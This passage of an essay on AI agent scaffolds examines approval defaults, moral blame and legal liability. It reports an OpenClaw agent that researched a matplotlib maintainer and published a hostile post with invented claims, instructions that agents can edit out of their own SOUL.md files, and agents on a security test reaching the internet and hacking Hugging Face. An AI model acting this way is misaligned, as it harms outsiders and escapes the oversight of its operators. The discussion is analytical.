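The sandbox may explain part of the difference, because users can more easily tolerate a default of asking when few actions need approval. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted users for the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven, and the agent stopped to ask the user after only three of the denials.

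### What each default favors

A scaffold that asks before acting prioritizes the user's final say over her time and attention. It works best for someone who understands the commands and isn't in a hurry. If she leaves the room, the work stops. If she stays and clicks through 50 prompts, she may have very little control over the work even though she formally approved all of it.

A scaffold that never prompts the user for approval favors speed, and the agent's mistakes may harm the user or an outsider, like the supplier in the inbox example.

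Automatic review is less neutral than it can look. It interrupts people only when something seems dangerous, and somebody has to define what counts as dangerous. In March, Anthropic's classifier treated pushing code directly to a project's main branch as a way of bypassing review, and blocked it by default. The current documentation lists it as allowed by default. A team that wants a second person to read every change would prefer the old rule, and a developer working alone would probably prefer the new one. The classifier also puts review ahead of speed by blocking the agent from merging a change that no human has approved, and privacy ahead of convenience by blocking it from publishing personal details that the user didn't specifically mention.

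Anthropic publishes the rules and its reasons for making auto mode the default. Van de Poel and Kroes require this kind of evidence before saying that a design embodies a ranking.

Auto mode changes what the model does as well as who reviews it. According to the documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had described such stops as an important kind of oversight, and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A user who accepts the default may not realize that, besides handing over approvals, she has made the agent less likely to ask her what she meant.

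A user can set limits in conversation. If she writes "don't push", the classifier will block pushes until she lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove her instruction, as may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw.

A maker might try to avoid favoring any option by setting no default and making each user choose when she first opens the scaffold. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention such required choices as an alternative to defaults. This would at least reach the people Vonk was worried about. But the maker would still decide which options to offer and how to describe them, and those decisions matter. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the prompt for a shell command can include a button that both approves the command and switches to auto mode.

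The scaffold also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. By default, OpenClaw refuses a command that needs approval if it can't reach anyone or the request times out. The operator can change that setting too, so that an unanswered request no longer blocks the command.

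## Who is morally responsible for the uses a scaffold encourages

When an agent does harm, the scaffold's maker, who chose the defaults, the operator who kept them and the model's developer can each blame the others. Deciding whether scaffolds are neutral wouldn't settle which of them is responsible. We can blame a company for selling drain cleaner without a childproof cap, without thinking that drain cleaner has values, because the company knows that small children open bottles.

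A person who uses a tool with a bad value built into it is also not excused by that value. Miller draws on the philosopher Eric Katz, who argues that the evil of the Nazi death camps was in the equipment itself. The furnaces had extra chambers to burn bodies faster, and they mixed the ashes of different people because no family would come to bury them. If Katz is right, the men who ran the furnaces used an evil tool, but nobody would blame them less for that.

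Albert Speer, the architect who became Hitler's armaments minister, used the idea of neutrality to protect himself. At the Nuremberg trials, he denied responsibility for the extermination of the Jews and presented himself as someone who dealt only with the technical side of buildings. He later admitted that he had also used the idea on other people, exploiting "the technician's often blind devotion to his task", because technology's apparent neutrality left them without scruples about their work.

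Miller concludes that believing in neutrality can help designers avoid blame and keep engineers from asking moral questions. That is a reason to be suspicious when a maker calls her scaffold neutral, but it doesn't refute the value-neutrality thesis. Pitt could say that Speer drew the wrong conclusion from the thesis, since if only people have values, an architect's choices are what we should judge. Miller also replied to Pitt that people can shift blame in either direction, so an operator could blame a scaffold's defaults while its maker blames the operator for not changing them.

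### Operators and makers

There is a reasonable case for holding the operator alone responsible for how a scaffold is used. The operator knows things the scaffold's maker can't, because she chooses the task, connects the accounts and can watch what the agent does, while the maker has written general-purpose software for strangers. A maker who had to answer for every use could hardly release anything. We also tend to trace harm to the last person who freely chose it, which is why we blame a burglar who climbs in with a ladder and not the company that made it.

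Both parts of this argument are weaker for agents than for ladders. The maker of the delete-and-send email assistant could have foreseen that some users would lose mail they wanted and that some outsiders would receive messages nobody had checked. Foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for blame, even though she couldn't have foreseen the lost receipt or the promise to the supplier. And the burglar chose to break in, whereas nobody at the firm chose to promise the supplier anything.

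Those who also blame the makers argue that makers chose which uses would be easy. An operator decides for one firm, but a default affects everyone who doesn't change it, and the experiments on defaults suggest that will be many people. Miller adds that technology can change what we expect of a responsible person. In the early years of the modern Olympics, sprints were decided by eye, but soon after photo-finish cameras became available, judges had to use them. Similarly, a maker may have done nothing wrong by releasing an agent without automatic review before anybody had built a good reviewer, but once good reviewers are cheap, she needs a reason to leave one out.

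Blaming the maker doesn't have to let the operator off, even partly, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide. If two drivers run red lights, collide and injure a pedestrian, one driver's carelessness doesn't make the other less careless. Only the compensation they owe has to add up to a fixed total, the pedestrian's losses. A person's share of the blame is therefore best understood as how much she deserves, whatever anyone else deserves.

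### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In the 1990s, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of "many hands" to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Many people had contributed to the machine and its use, and none had intended harm. An agent can have even more contributors, including the people who trained the model, wrote the scaffold, run the mail service and set the agent to work. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, call this "distributed causation" because no single actor controls every step.

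Nissenbaum saw the problem of many hands as an obstacle to working out who is accountable, and warned against treating it as proof that nobody is. People rarely control every link in a chain. A pharmacist doesn't control what the doctor prescribes or whether the patient reads the label, but we can still blame him for putting the wrong drug in the bottle. Blame is harder to assign when everybody took reasonable care and the harm came from the combination. A scaffold's maker may sensibly have it shorten long conversations, and an operator may sensibly give safety instructions in conversation, but together these choices can produce an agent that has lost its instructions.

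The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it. A machine that changes its own rules as it operates may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted or prevented. Blaming either would then be unjust, and there is no point in blaming the machine. Most agents don't retrain their models as they run, but some can rewrite their standing instructions, which may make them just as hard to predict.

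One reply is that people can know that something is unpredictable. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but she knows enough to keep it on a lead. Medsker and Virmani also reply that the word "autonomous" has two meanings. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for someone who can reflect on moral principles and adopt them. Confusing the two, they argue, lets people explain a failure by the system's "autonomous behavior" and stop looking for the human decisions behind it. If an agent deletes a company's live database, people defined the permissions that allowed this and authorized the agent's use.

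These replies narrow the gap but don't close it. Someone who set the permissions didn't necessarily set them carelessly. If the risk was small, the benefit was large and everyone took sensible precautions, nobody may deserve blame for an accident that happens anyway. People can still agree in advance to answer for such accidents, as Vonk did with Claude Code's auto mode. Victims would then have someone to turn to, even if that person had done nothing wrong.

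### How to judge a maker

How much blame a maker deserves depends partly on whether she could have foreseen this kind of harm, what drawbacks a safer default would have had, how skilled she could expect operators to be, how clearly she warned them, and whether she can still change the product.

The problems a scaffold's maker can foresee depend partly on what has already gone wrong. Before February 2026, she might honestly have said she had never thought about an agent losing a safety instruction in a long conversation. That excuse became much weaker after the reports about Summer Yue's inbox.

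The time a safer default takes is easy to underestimate. Suppose 10,000 people each send five emails a day through an agent and take four seconds to approve each one. Together they spend about 56 hours a day on approvals. If one email in 50,000 would do serious harm, there is one to catch each day. But if users catch only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, the approval step prevents about one serious harm a week and takes roughly 400 hours of users' time. That could be worth it if an email might get someone fired, but probably not if it would only cause embarrassment. The harm may also fall on outsiders who spend no time on approvals, so a maker who thinks only about her customers will probably require too few.

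A maker who offers her scaffold to beginners should expect them to keep the defaults and misunderstand the settings. If installing the scaffold takes a programmer, she can leave more to the operator. Specific warnings also shift some responsibility to operators, provided the operators can do something about the danger. An operator can respond to "this agent can send email without asking you" by checking a setting, but learns almost nothing from "AI can make mistakes". Even a clear warning doesn't protect an outsider like the supplier, who never sees it.

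A company that runs its scaffold as an online service can change it for every user within a day. If it learns of a danger and does nothing, we can blame it for the delay even if its original design was reasonable. Someone who only publishes code has less control, since operators may never install her updates.

### Unpaid open-source authors

Many people write scaffolds in their spare time and give them away. We can't expect a volunteer to run a safety team or investigate every complaint. Her users pay nothing for the code, and they can inspect and change it. If volunteers were held responsible for every bad use, many would stop publishing, and everyone would lose software that is mostly useful.

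But an outsider who suffers harm hasn't accepted a gift or agreed to a licence. Someone who hangs a free swing in a public park should still check the rope. So working unpaid reduces an author's duties to her users more than her duties to strangers. It also excuses some omissions better than others. She may not have time for months of testing, but she can make a cautious setting the default in a few minutes.

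Her control is also limited, since she can correct her own version but can't recall the copies. If someone else publishes a version without the safeguards, that person deserves most of the blame for removing them. Her excuses weaken if the project attracts money and other contributors, because she may then be able to afford precautions that she couldn't before.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

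In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the scaffold Summer Yue had used. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change. The project required a human to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn.

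The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. The attack speculated that he was insecure and afraid of competition, and presented invented details as facts. In *Two Hours of War* (2026), a follow-up on its own blog, the agent planned to "Monitor if Scott responds or doubles down". It later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to its blog rather than his.

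The operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published extracts from the statement. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to the statement, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent had instructions to find bugs, submit fixes and blog frequently, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When it reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

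The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

OpenClaw agents get their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file began by describing it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or let humans intimidate it. The file also included the line "Don't be an asshole", but a few words later came "Everything else is fair game." The operator didn't know when the line about not standing down was added to the file, which the agent could edit.

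OpenClaw's makers provided the program and a template for SOUL.md. According to Shambaugh, they told agents in February's default file to "have opinions" and to "be resourceful before asking", and invited them to update the file as they learned who they were. By July, they had also told agents in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md* to be careful with anything public and added, "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." MJ Rathbun's file contains neither caution.

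At least some of this caution was probably in the template in February. ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*, which was online on the day of the attack, lists a section on boundaries in the official template. One user's *SOUL.md* (2026), dated 24 March, includes the warning about external actions. Neither document shows the exact wording in February, but if the warnings were there, either the operator or the agent removed them.

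Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His evidence includes the account's activity records, which show that it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That makes a human impostor unlikely, but the operator could still have sent the agent a short message telling it to hit back. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that prompting one to do it would also be trivial.

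Shambaugh thinks it matters less than many people suppose whether anyone ordered the attack, since either possibility is bad for future victims. That is reasonable as a view of how worried to be, but the distinction matters a great deal for blame, because ordering an attack on someone is much worse than failing to prevent one.

### Assigning the blame

The operator does badly on nearly every criterion, even if the statement is entirely true. Some hostile public reply was easy to foresee, though the operator may not have imagined this kind of attack, since Shambaugh knew of no earlier one by an agent. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, points out that matplotlib had published a clear policy on AI contributions, so a rejection was likely, and the file instructed the agent to push back. The virtual machine shows that the operator had considered what the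 agent might do to its owner, but the operator took no comparable precaution for the strangers the agent would deal with.

The operator could easily have taken precautions. The blog was meant to record the agent's work, and a private file would have done that as well. Setting up a virtual machine and several models also took some skill, so the operator was not a beginner who had trusted the defaults.

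In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent argued against blaming its operator. It claimed that a boss who corrects an employee only after bad behavior bears less responsibility than one who urges restraint beforehand. But a boss who gave no warning usually deserves more of the blame. The agent also asked what an operator could do besides add a note to the system prompt. The operator could have denied the agent access to the blog, required approval for each post, or switched the agent off.

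OpenClaw's makers have more of an excuse. They didn't write the line about a programming god, and they probably told agents to be careful in public. But they let an agent edit the file containing that instruction, so they could have foreseen that the instruction might disappear. They also encouraged operators to make agents less bland. In their guide to the file, which may have been written after the attack, they say that "Sharp beats vague" and warn against turning the file into "a security policy dump".

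A writer at the security firm Aikido, whom Shambaugh quotes, thinks OpenClaw is useful only when it is dangerous. If so, a safer default would make it much less useful. But this agent could have fixed bugs without being able to publish posts about named people without restriction. Requiring approval for public posts would have left most of its work unaffected. That requirement might not have stopped this operator, who kept telling the agent not to ask, but anyone who approved the attack could no longer deny having a part in it.

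How much blame each party deserves depends on the moral theory and on what actually happened:

| Theory | If the operator wrote a combative file | If the agent's own edits made it combative | If the operator ordered the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | The operator, for carelessness | The operator, for poor supervision | The operator, for a deliberate attack |
| Makers as well | Mostly the operator, and OpenClaw's makers a little | The operator, and OpenClaw's makers rather more | Almost entirely the operator |
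| Many hands | The operator, OpenClaw's makers and the model's developer | The same people, and perhaps those behind Moltbook | Mainly the operator, then the model's developer |
| Responsibility gap | Little or no gap | Possibly a gap for the attack itself | No gap |

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* names OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where this agent had spent some time, as the alleged developers. It lists both the unknown operator and the agent as deployers but doesn't identify the model. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such attacks when people ask through their websites, so the developer of a model that did write one may deserve some blame. But nobody has established which model it was, partly because the operator kept switching models. To that extent, the operator created the problem of many hands and shouldn't benefit from it.

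The second row of the table fits the evidence best. Blaming the operator alone ignores the makers' decision to let agents rewrite their own cautions. The gap theory is most plausible if the agent became combative through many small edits that nobody saw. Even so, the operator would be responsible for leaving the agent running for six days, because by then they knew what it had done and could have stopped it.

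OpenClaw's makers can still change the template, but a new version may not reach agents already running, because an operator saves the template as a file in the agent's own workspace. By late November, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* no longer contained the two cautions from July. Instead, it contained an instruction to check before "public or outbound actions nobody asked for". That instruction might not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh, because the operator had asked for frequent blog posts.

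## How the law divides liability among scaffold makers, model developers and users

To sue, someone who loses money or data because of an agent has to bring a kind of claim that courts recognise and prove each part of it against a particular defendant. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question in its title "wide open". But courts have long dealt with careless people, dangerous products and those who help wrongdoers, and they can apply the same rules to a scaffold without deciding whether software has values.

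### What a claimant would have to show

This table gives a simplified version of US law, which varies from state to state.

| Claim | Against the scaffold maker | Against the model developer | Against the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A careful maker would have chosen safer tools or defaults | A careful developer would have trained or tested the model better | A careful operator would have changed the settings or watched the agent |
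| Defective design | A reasonable alternative scaffold would have prevented the harm | A reasonable alternative model would have prevented it | Usually unavailable, because the operator sold no product |
| Failure to warn | The maker left out a warning that would have changed what the operator did | The developer hid or overlooked a tendency that scaffold makers needed to know about | The operator had a duty to warn the people affected and didn't |
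| Agency | The agent was acting for the maker | The agent was acting for the developer | The operator gave the agent authority, or appeared to |
| Helping another's wrong | The maker meant to help someone do wrong | The developer meant to help someone do wrong | Usually unnecessary, because the operator is the one accused of the wrong |

In a negligence case, the claimant must also show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and that the carelessness caused a foreseeable loss. Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

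*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. In the earlier example of 10,000 people approving emails, users spent about 400 hours for each serious harm they prevented. If their time is worth $40 an hour, preventing one harm costs $16,000, so leaving approvals off would be careless only if a typical serious harm costs more than that. Juries rarely do this sum, but it shows why the same default could be reasonable for office email and careless for bank transfers.

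The kind of loss may be a bigger obstacle than the standard of care. US courts generally don't let strangers recover in negligence for financial losses that don't stem from injury or property damage. The supplier in the inbox example would probably run into this rule if he sued the scaffold maker over a promised delivery date. The firm that installed the scaffold faces a different obstacle, because software licences usually disclaim liability. The MIT licence, for instance, offers the code "as is". These terms don't bind the supplier, who never agreed to them.

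In many states, a claimant who alleges a defective design must identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. An experiment that swaps the scaffold and keeps the model and task fixed makes the same kind of comparison. Finding an alternative should be easy, since it may be another setting in the same program or an earlier version, but showing that it would have prevented the loss is harder. If someone sued Anthropic for making auto mode the default in Claude Code, the company could point to how rarely its paid testers refused dangerous commands and argue that manual approval wouldn't have prevented the loss.

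American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product, and many have treated it as a service or as information. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, treating its app as a product for those claims.

A company that supplies a sound component is usually liable only if it played a substantial part in fitting it into the final product. This rule matters when a scaffold is dangerous with some models and not others, as DrugAgent was in the tests on chemistry requests. If neither the model nor the scaffold is defective alone, the obvious defendant is whoever combined them. That could be a scaffold maker who bundles a model with its software, or an operator who picks the model from a menu.

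Claimants often lose failure-to-warn cases on causation, because they must show that a warning would have changed what happened. An operator who never reads the settings page will struggle to prove that a warning there would have changed what he did. Even if the maker did give a warning, a court may find the design defective if the maker could easily have made it safer.

Agency law makes people answerable for what others do with their authority. Software can't be a legal agent because it isn't a person, but other legal rules produce similar results. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a program can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, suggests that disputes over consumers' agents will depend on how much authority the consumer delegated, whether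 outsiders could reasonably rely on the agent, and which confirmations its workflow included. A scaffold's approval prompt could therefore become evidence. If the employee had approved the promise to the supplier, the firm could hardly disown it. Even if she hadn't, the supplier could argue that the message looked authorised because it came from the firm's own address.

Either way, his claim is against the firm. To reach the scaffold maker through agency law, he would have to show that the assistant was acting for the maker, and it normally acts for the maker's customer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took a similar view of who should pay. Air Canada's chatbot had described a refund policy that didn't exist, and the airline argued that the bot was responsible for its own statements. shyanming recounts in *Agency Is Not a Metaphor* that the tribunal held the airline to what the bot had told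 its customer. The tribunal decided the case as a careless misstatement, not under agency law.

### Video recorders, file sharing, guns and internet access

Courts have developed their rules for general-purpose tools mainly in cases about helping someone else do wrong, starting with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Film studios sued Sony because people were using its Betamax recorder to tape television programs. Surveys showed that most owners taped a program to watch it once later and then erased it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". It didn't need to determine what share of taping was lawful, because taping programs to watch later was lawful and common enough to meet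 that standard by itself.

Almost any email or coding scaffold would pass this test, but the protection is narrow. The ruling prevents a court from holding the seller liable for customers' infringement merely because it sold the machine. Sony would still have been liable for a Betamax that caught fire, even though the machine could be used for lawful taping. Sony also had no contact with its customers after the sale, whereas a company that runs its scaffold as an online service can observe and change what the software does.

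In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two companies whose file-sharing programs also had lawful uses. It held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, if clear statements or other active steps show that object. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, a service already in legal trouble over mass infringement. Neither had tried to develop filters, and both earned more from advertising as use of their software grew. The Court treated the missing filters as support for the other evidence of their purpose. In a footnote, it added that failing to prevent infringement could not by itself make a company liable if its product had substantial lawful uses.

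A permissive default is much like a missing filter, so it would help a claimant only if she had other evidence that the maker wanted people to break the law. A scaffold's default prompt might be that evidence. Suppose a research scaffold's prompt includes an instruction to look for pirated copies whenever an article is behind a paywall. Users never see that instruction, so the maker might argue that it encouraged nobody. *Grokster* suggests that this defence would fail. One company had designed advertisements aimed at Napster's users, and the Court thought it didn't matter whether they had ever run, because they still showed the company's intent.

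The U.S. Supreme Court returned to general-purpose products in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. A federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun makers over the criminal misuse of their guns, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had themselves broken the law by aiding and abetting the dealers' illegal sales.

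The justices unanimously held that its complaint fell short. They relied on another of Hand's formulas, that a person who aids a crime must take part in it "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The manufacturers sold to everyone on the same terms, and failing to police the dealers was at most indifference. Their failure to design tamper-proof serial numbers wasn't enough either. The Court contrasted them with the mail-order pharmacy in a 1943 case. The pharmacy sold one doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. It had offered him special discounts and pressed him to buy, despite warnings from the authorities.

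A scaffold maker who gives every customer the same permissive default looks more like the gun manufacturers than the pharmacy. A claimant would have to prove that the maker wanted the crime to succeed, though she could argue that the maker actively turned approvals off while the manufacturers only left out a safeguard. The ruling protects scaffold makers less in other kinds of cases. Mexico's underlying complaint was that the manufacturers had been careless, but the statute prevented it from suing on that basis. No such statute protects scaffold makers, so a claimant can argue carelessness directly.

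The latest of these rulings is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, a company working for the music industry sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices that customers' connections had been used to infringe copyright. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

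All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. Seven held that a supplier is liable for contributing only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement, and that knowing customers will infringe is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that this seemingly ends an older standard, under which a supplier could be liable for knowingly making a material contribution.

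Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the rule too narrow. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, and pointed out that the law sometimes infers intent when a person is practically certain of the consequences. She wrote that the majority's rule would let a provider safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that his last provider cut him off for piracy.

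The disagreement matters for hosted scaffolds because their makers may have a record of every tool call, whereas Cox could trace an infringement to a household or a coffee shop but not to a person. Under the majority's view, that knowledge alone would not make a scaffold maker liable for a customer's copyright infringement. Under Sotomayor's view, the maker could be liable if it was nearly certain what a particular customer was about to do and kept helping. *Cox* did not change a separate copyright rule for those who profit directly from infringement and decline to use their power to stop it. That rule fits a company that hosts a scaffold better than one that only publishes code.

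### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines software as a product and so avoids the American dispute about software. According to the European Parliament's summary, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems among the products covered.

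A claimant under the directive has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. In some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts consider its design, instructions, foreseeable use, and any ability to keep learning. If the manufacturer keeps control through updates, its responsibility for defects continues after the sale. A maker that changes a default in an update could therefore be liable for a defect that the original version didn't have.

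The directive also covers component manufacturers, as the definitions in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* show. If a scaffold maker builds a defective model into its product and this makes the agent defective, the claimant can sue both the scaffold maker and the model developer, and either may have to pay her in full.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A father whose agent erases the family photographs could have a claim. The firm in the inbox example could not claim for its lost mail, nor could the supplier claim for a wasted delivery. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, would need a diagnosed psychological injury to claim.

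The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a scaffold on a public code site is not liable under it. If a company builds that code into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the code. Software loses the exemption if the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data in exchange and uses the data for more than improving security or compatibility. A company that gives its scaffold away to sell access to its model is a harder case, since courts would have to decide whether that counts as commercial activity.

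The EU's AI Act mainly imposes duties on companies and doesn't create a right to compensation. It defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge. According to the Act's recitals, a model becomes part of an AI system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A company that combines its scaffold with another firm's model and sells the result under its own brand is therefore the system's provider. The other firm is the model's provider, and a business that uses the agent is a deployer.

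The provider is harder to identify when a scaffold comes without a model. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from inputs, which a scaffold can't do alone. An operator who connects a model and uses the combination under its own name may therefore be both provider and deployer. Srinivasan (2026) reports a related criticism that dividing responsibility between providers and deployers leaves gaps when an agent does things at run time that its original design didn't cover.

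The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims based on fault easier to prove. As an article on AIhub notes, it has been withdrawn, so people with losses outside the product rules must rely on each country's law.

### Lawsuits instead of rules in the United States

The Trump administration prefers liability to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Under Bessent's principle, it is unclear who counts as the creator when an agent's scaffold and model come from different companies.

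Existing law also doesn't always give a victim someone to sue. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) recounts how OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test in July 2026 reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to establish when no person wanted the break-in. Claims for aiding and abetting don't fill the gap, because they require someone else to have committed the wrong, like the people who copied the music in *Grokster* or made the illegal sales in the gun case. If an agent breaks into a computer without anyone intending it, there may be no guilty person for the scaffold maker to have helped.

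Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, on the law and policy forum Just Security, Weil (2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), on the same forum, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. "No one" is probably too strong as a general description, since the victim of a break-in could still argue that whoever ran the test was negligent. But she would have to prove carelessness, and the rule against recovering purely financial losses might block her claim.

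Two proposals in Congress would change this. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. As Stanciuc describes it, the senators' bill concerns what models can do. But a model's ability to hack also depends on whether its scaffold supplies a command line and network access, so a law that covered only model developers would leave out some of the people who could prevent an attack.

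Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording probably covers a company that sells a complete agent, but someone who publishes only a scaffold might deny having developed any AI. Claimants still have to prove their case, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else, such as the agent's operator, was at fault.

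Legal scholars disagree about how much more has to change. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits traditional tort law. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that he sees distinctive problems only with complex systems and with systems that benefit third parties, and that he favors targeted refinements. An article in Lawfare makes a similar case for ordinary product principles, because the developer of an agent or system can usually do most to reduce its risks and can spread the cost through its prices. This argument is persuasive when one company supplies the whole agent, but less so for an open-source scaffold, whose author charges nothing for it and so cannot spread the cost that way.

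Others think the difficulty lies in dividing responsibility among several companies. The European think tank interface suggests learning from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. By analogy, liability could move from the user to the scaffold maker when the agent acts without asking for approval. But the analogy works only if one company is responsible for the whole machine, and shyanming objects that "AI agents have no single Volvo". Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records of what each part of a system did, which would at least give courts evidence for dividing liability.

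Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center draw on medieval English law on animals to classify AI systems. In Farrar's account, they sort systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and a dangerous one with an owner is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. Open-source models that thousands of people copy and modify are like foxes, which people mostly tolerated. A dangerous system that nobody controls is like a wolf. A scaffold's classification would depend mostly on whether an operator can be found. The same OpenClaw code could be a pit bull on a company's server and closer to a wolf if an anonymous operator sets it loose.

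### The product or the maker's purpose

In a design-defect case, a court examines the product, its foreseeable uses and the available alternatives, so a maker with excellent intentions can lose. Inducement liability depends instead on the maker's purpose, so a maker who was merely careless should win.

The charity and the gang published identical scaffolds, so if the software had a flaw that erased users' files, a court applying design law would have the same reason to find both copies defective. If people used the software for fraud, a court applying inducement law would have to find evidence that the gang intended this in its words and actions. Design law is therefore closer to accounts that locate an artifact's value in what it enables, and inducement law is closer to accounts based on the designers' intentions.

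The match is only approximate, because courts use each kind of evidence in both kinds of case. In *Grokster*, the missing filters helped prove what the companies intended. In a design case, an engineer's memo about lost mail can help prove that the risk was foreseeable. Pitt could accept both bodies of law, since neither requires a court to find that the code contains a value, and the defendant is always a person or a company.
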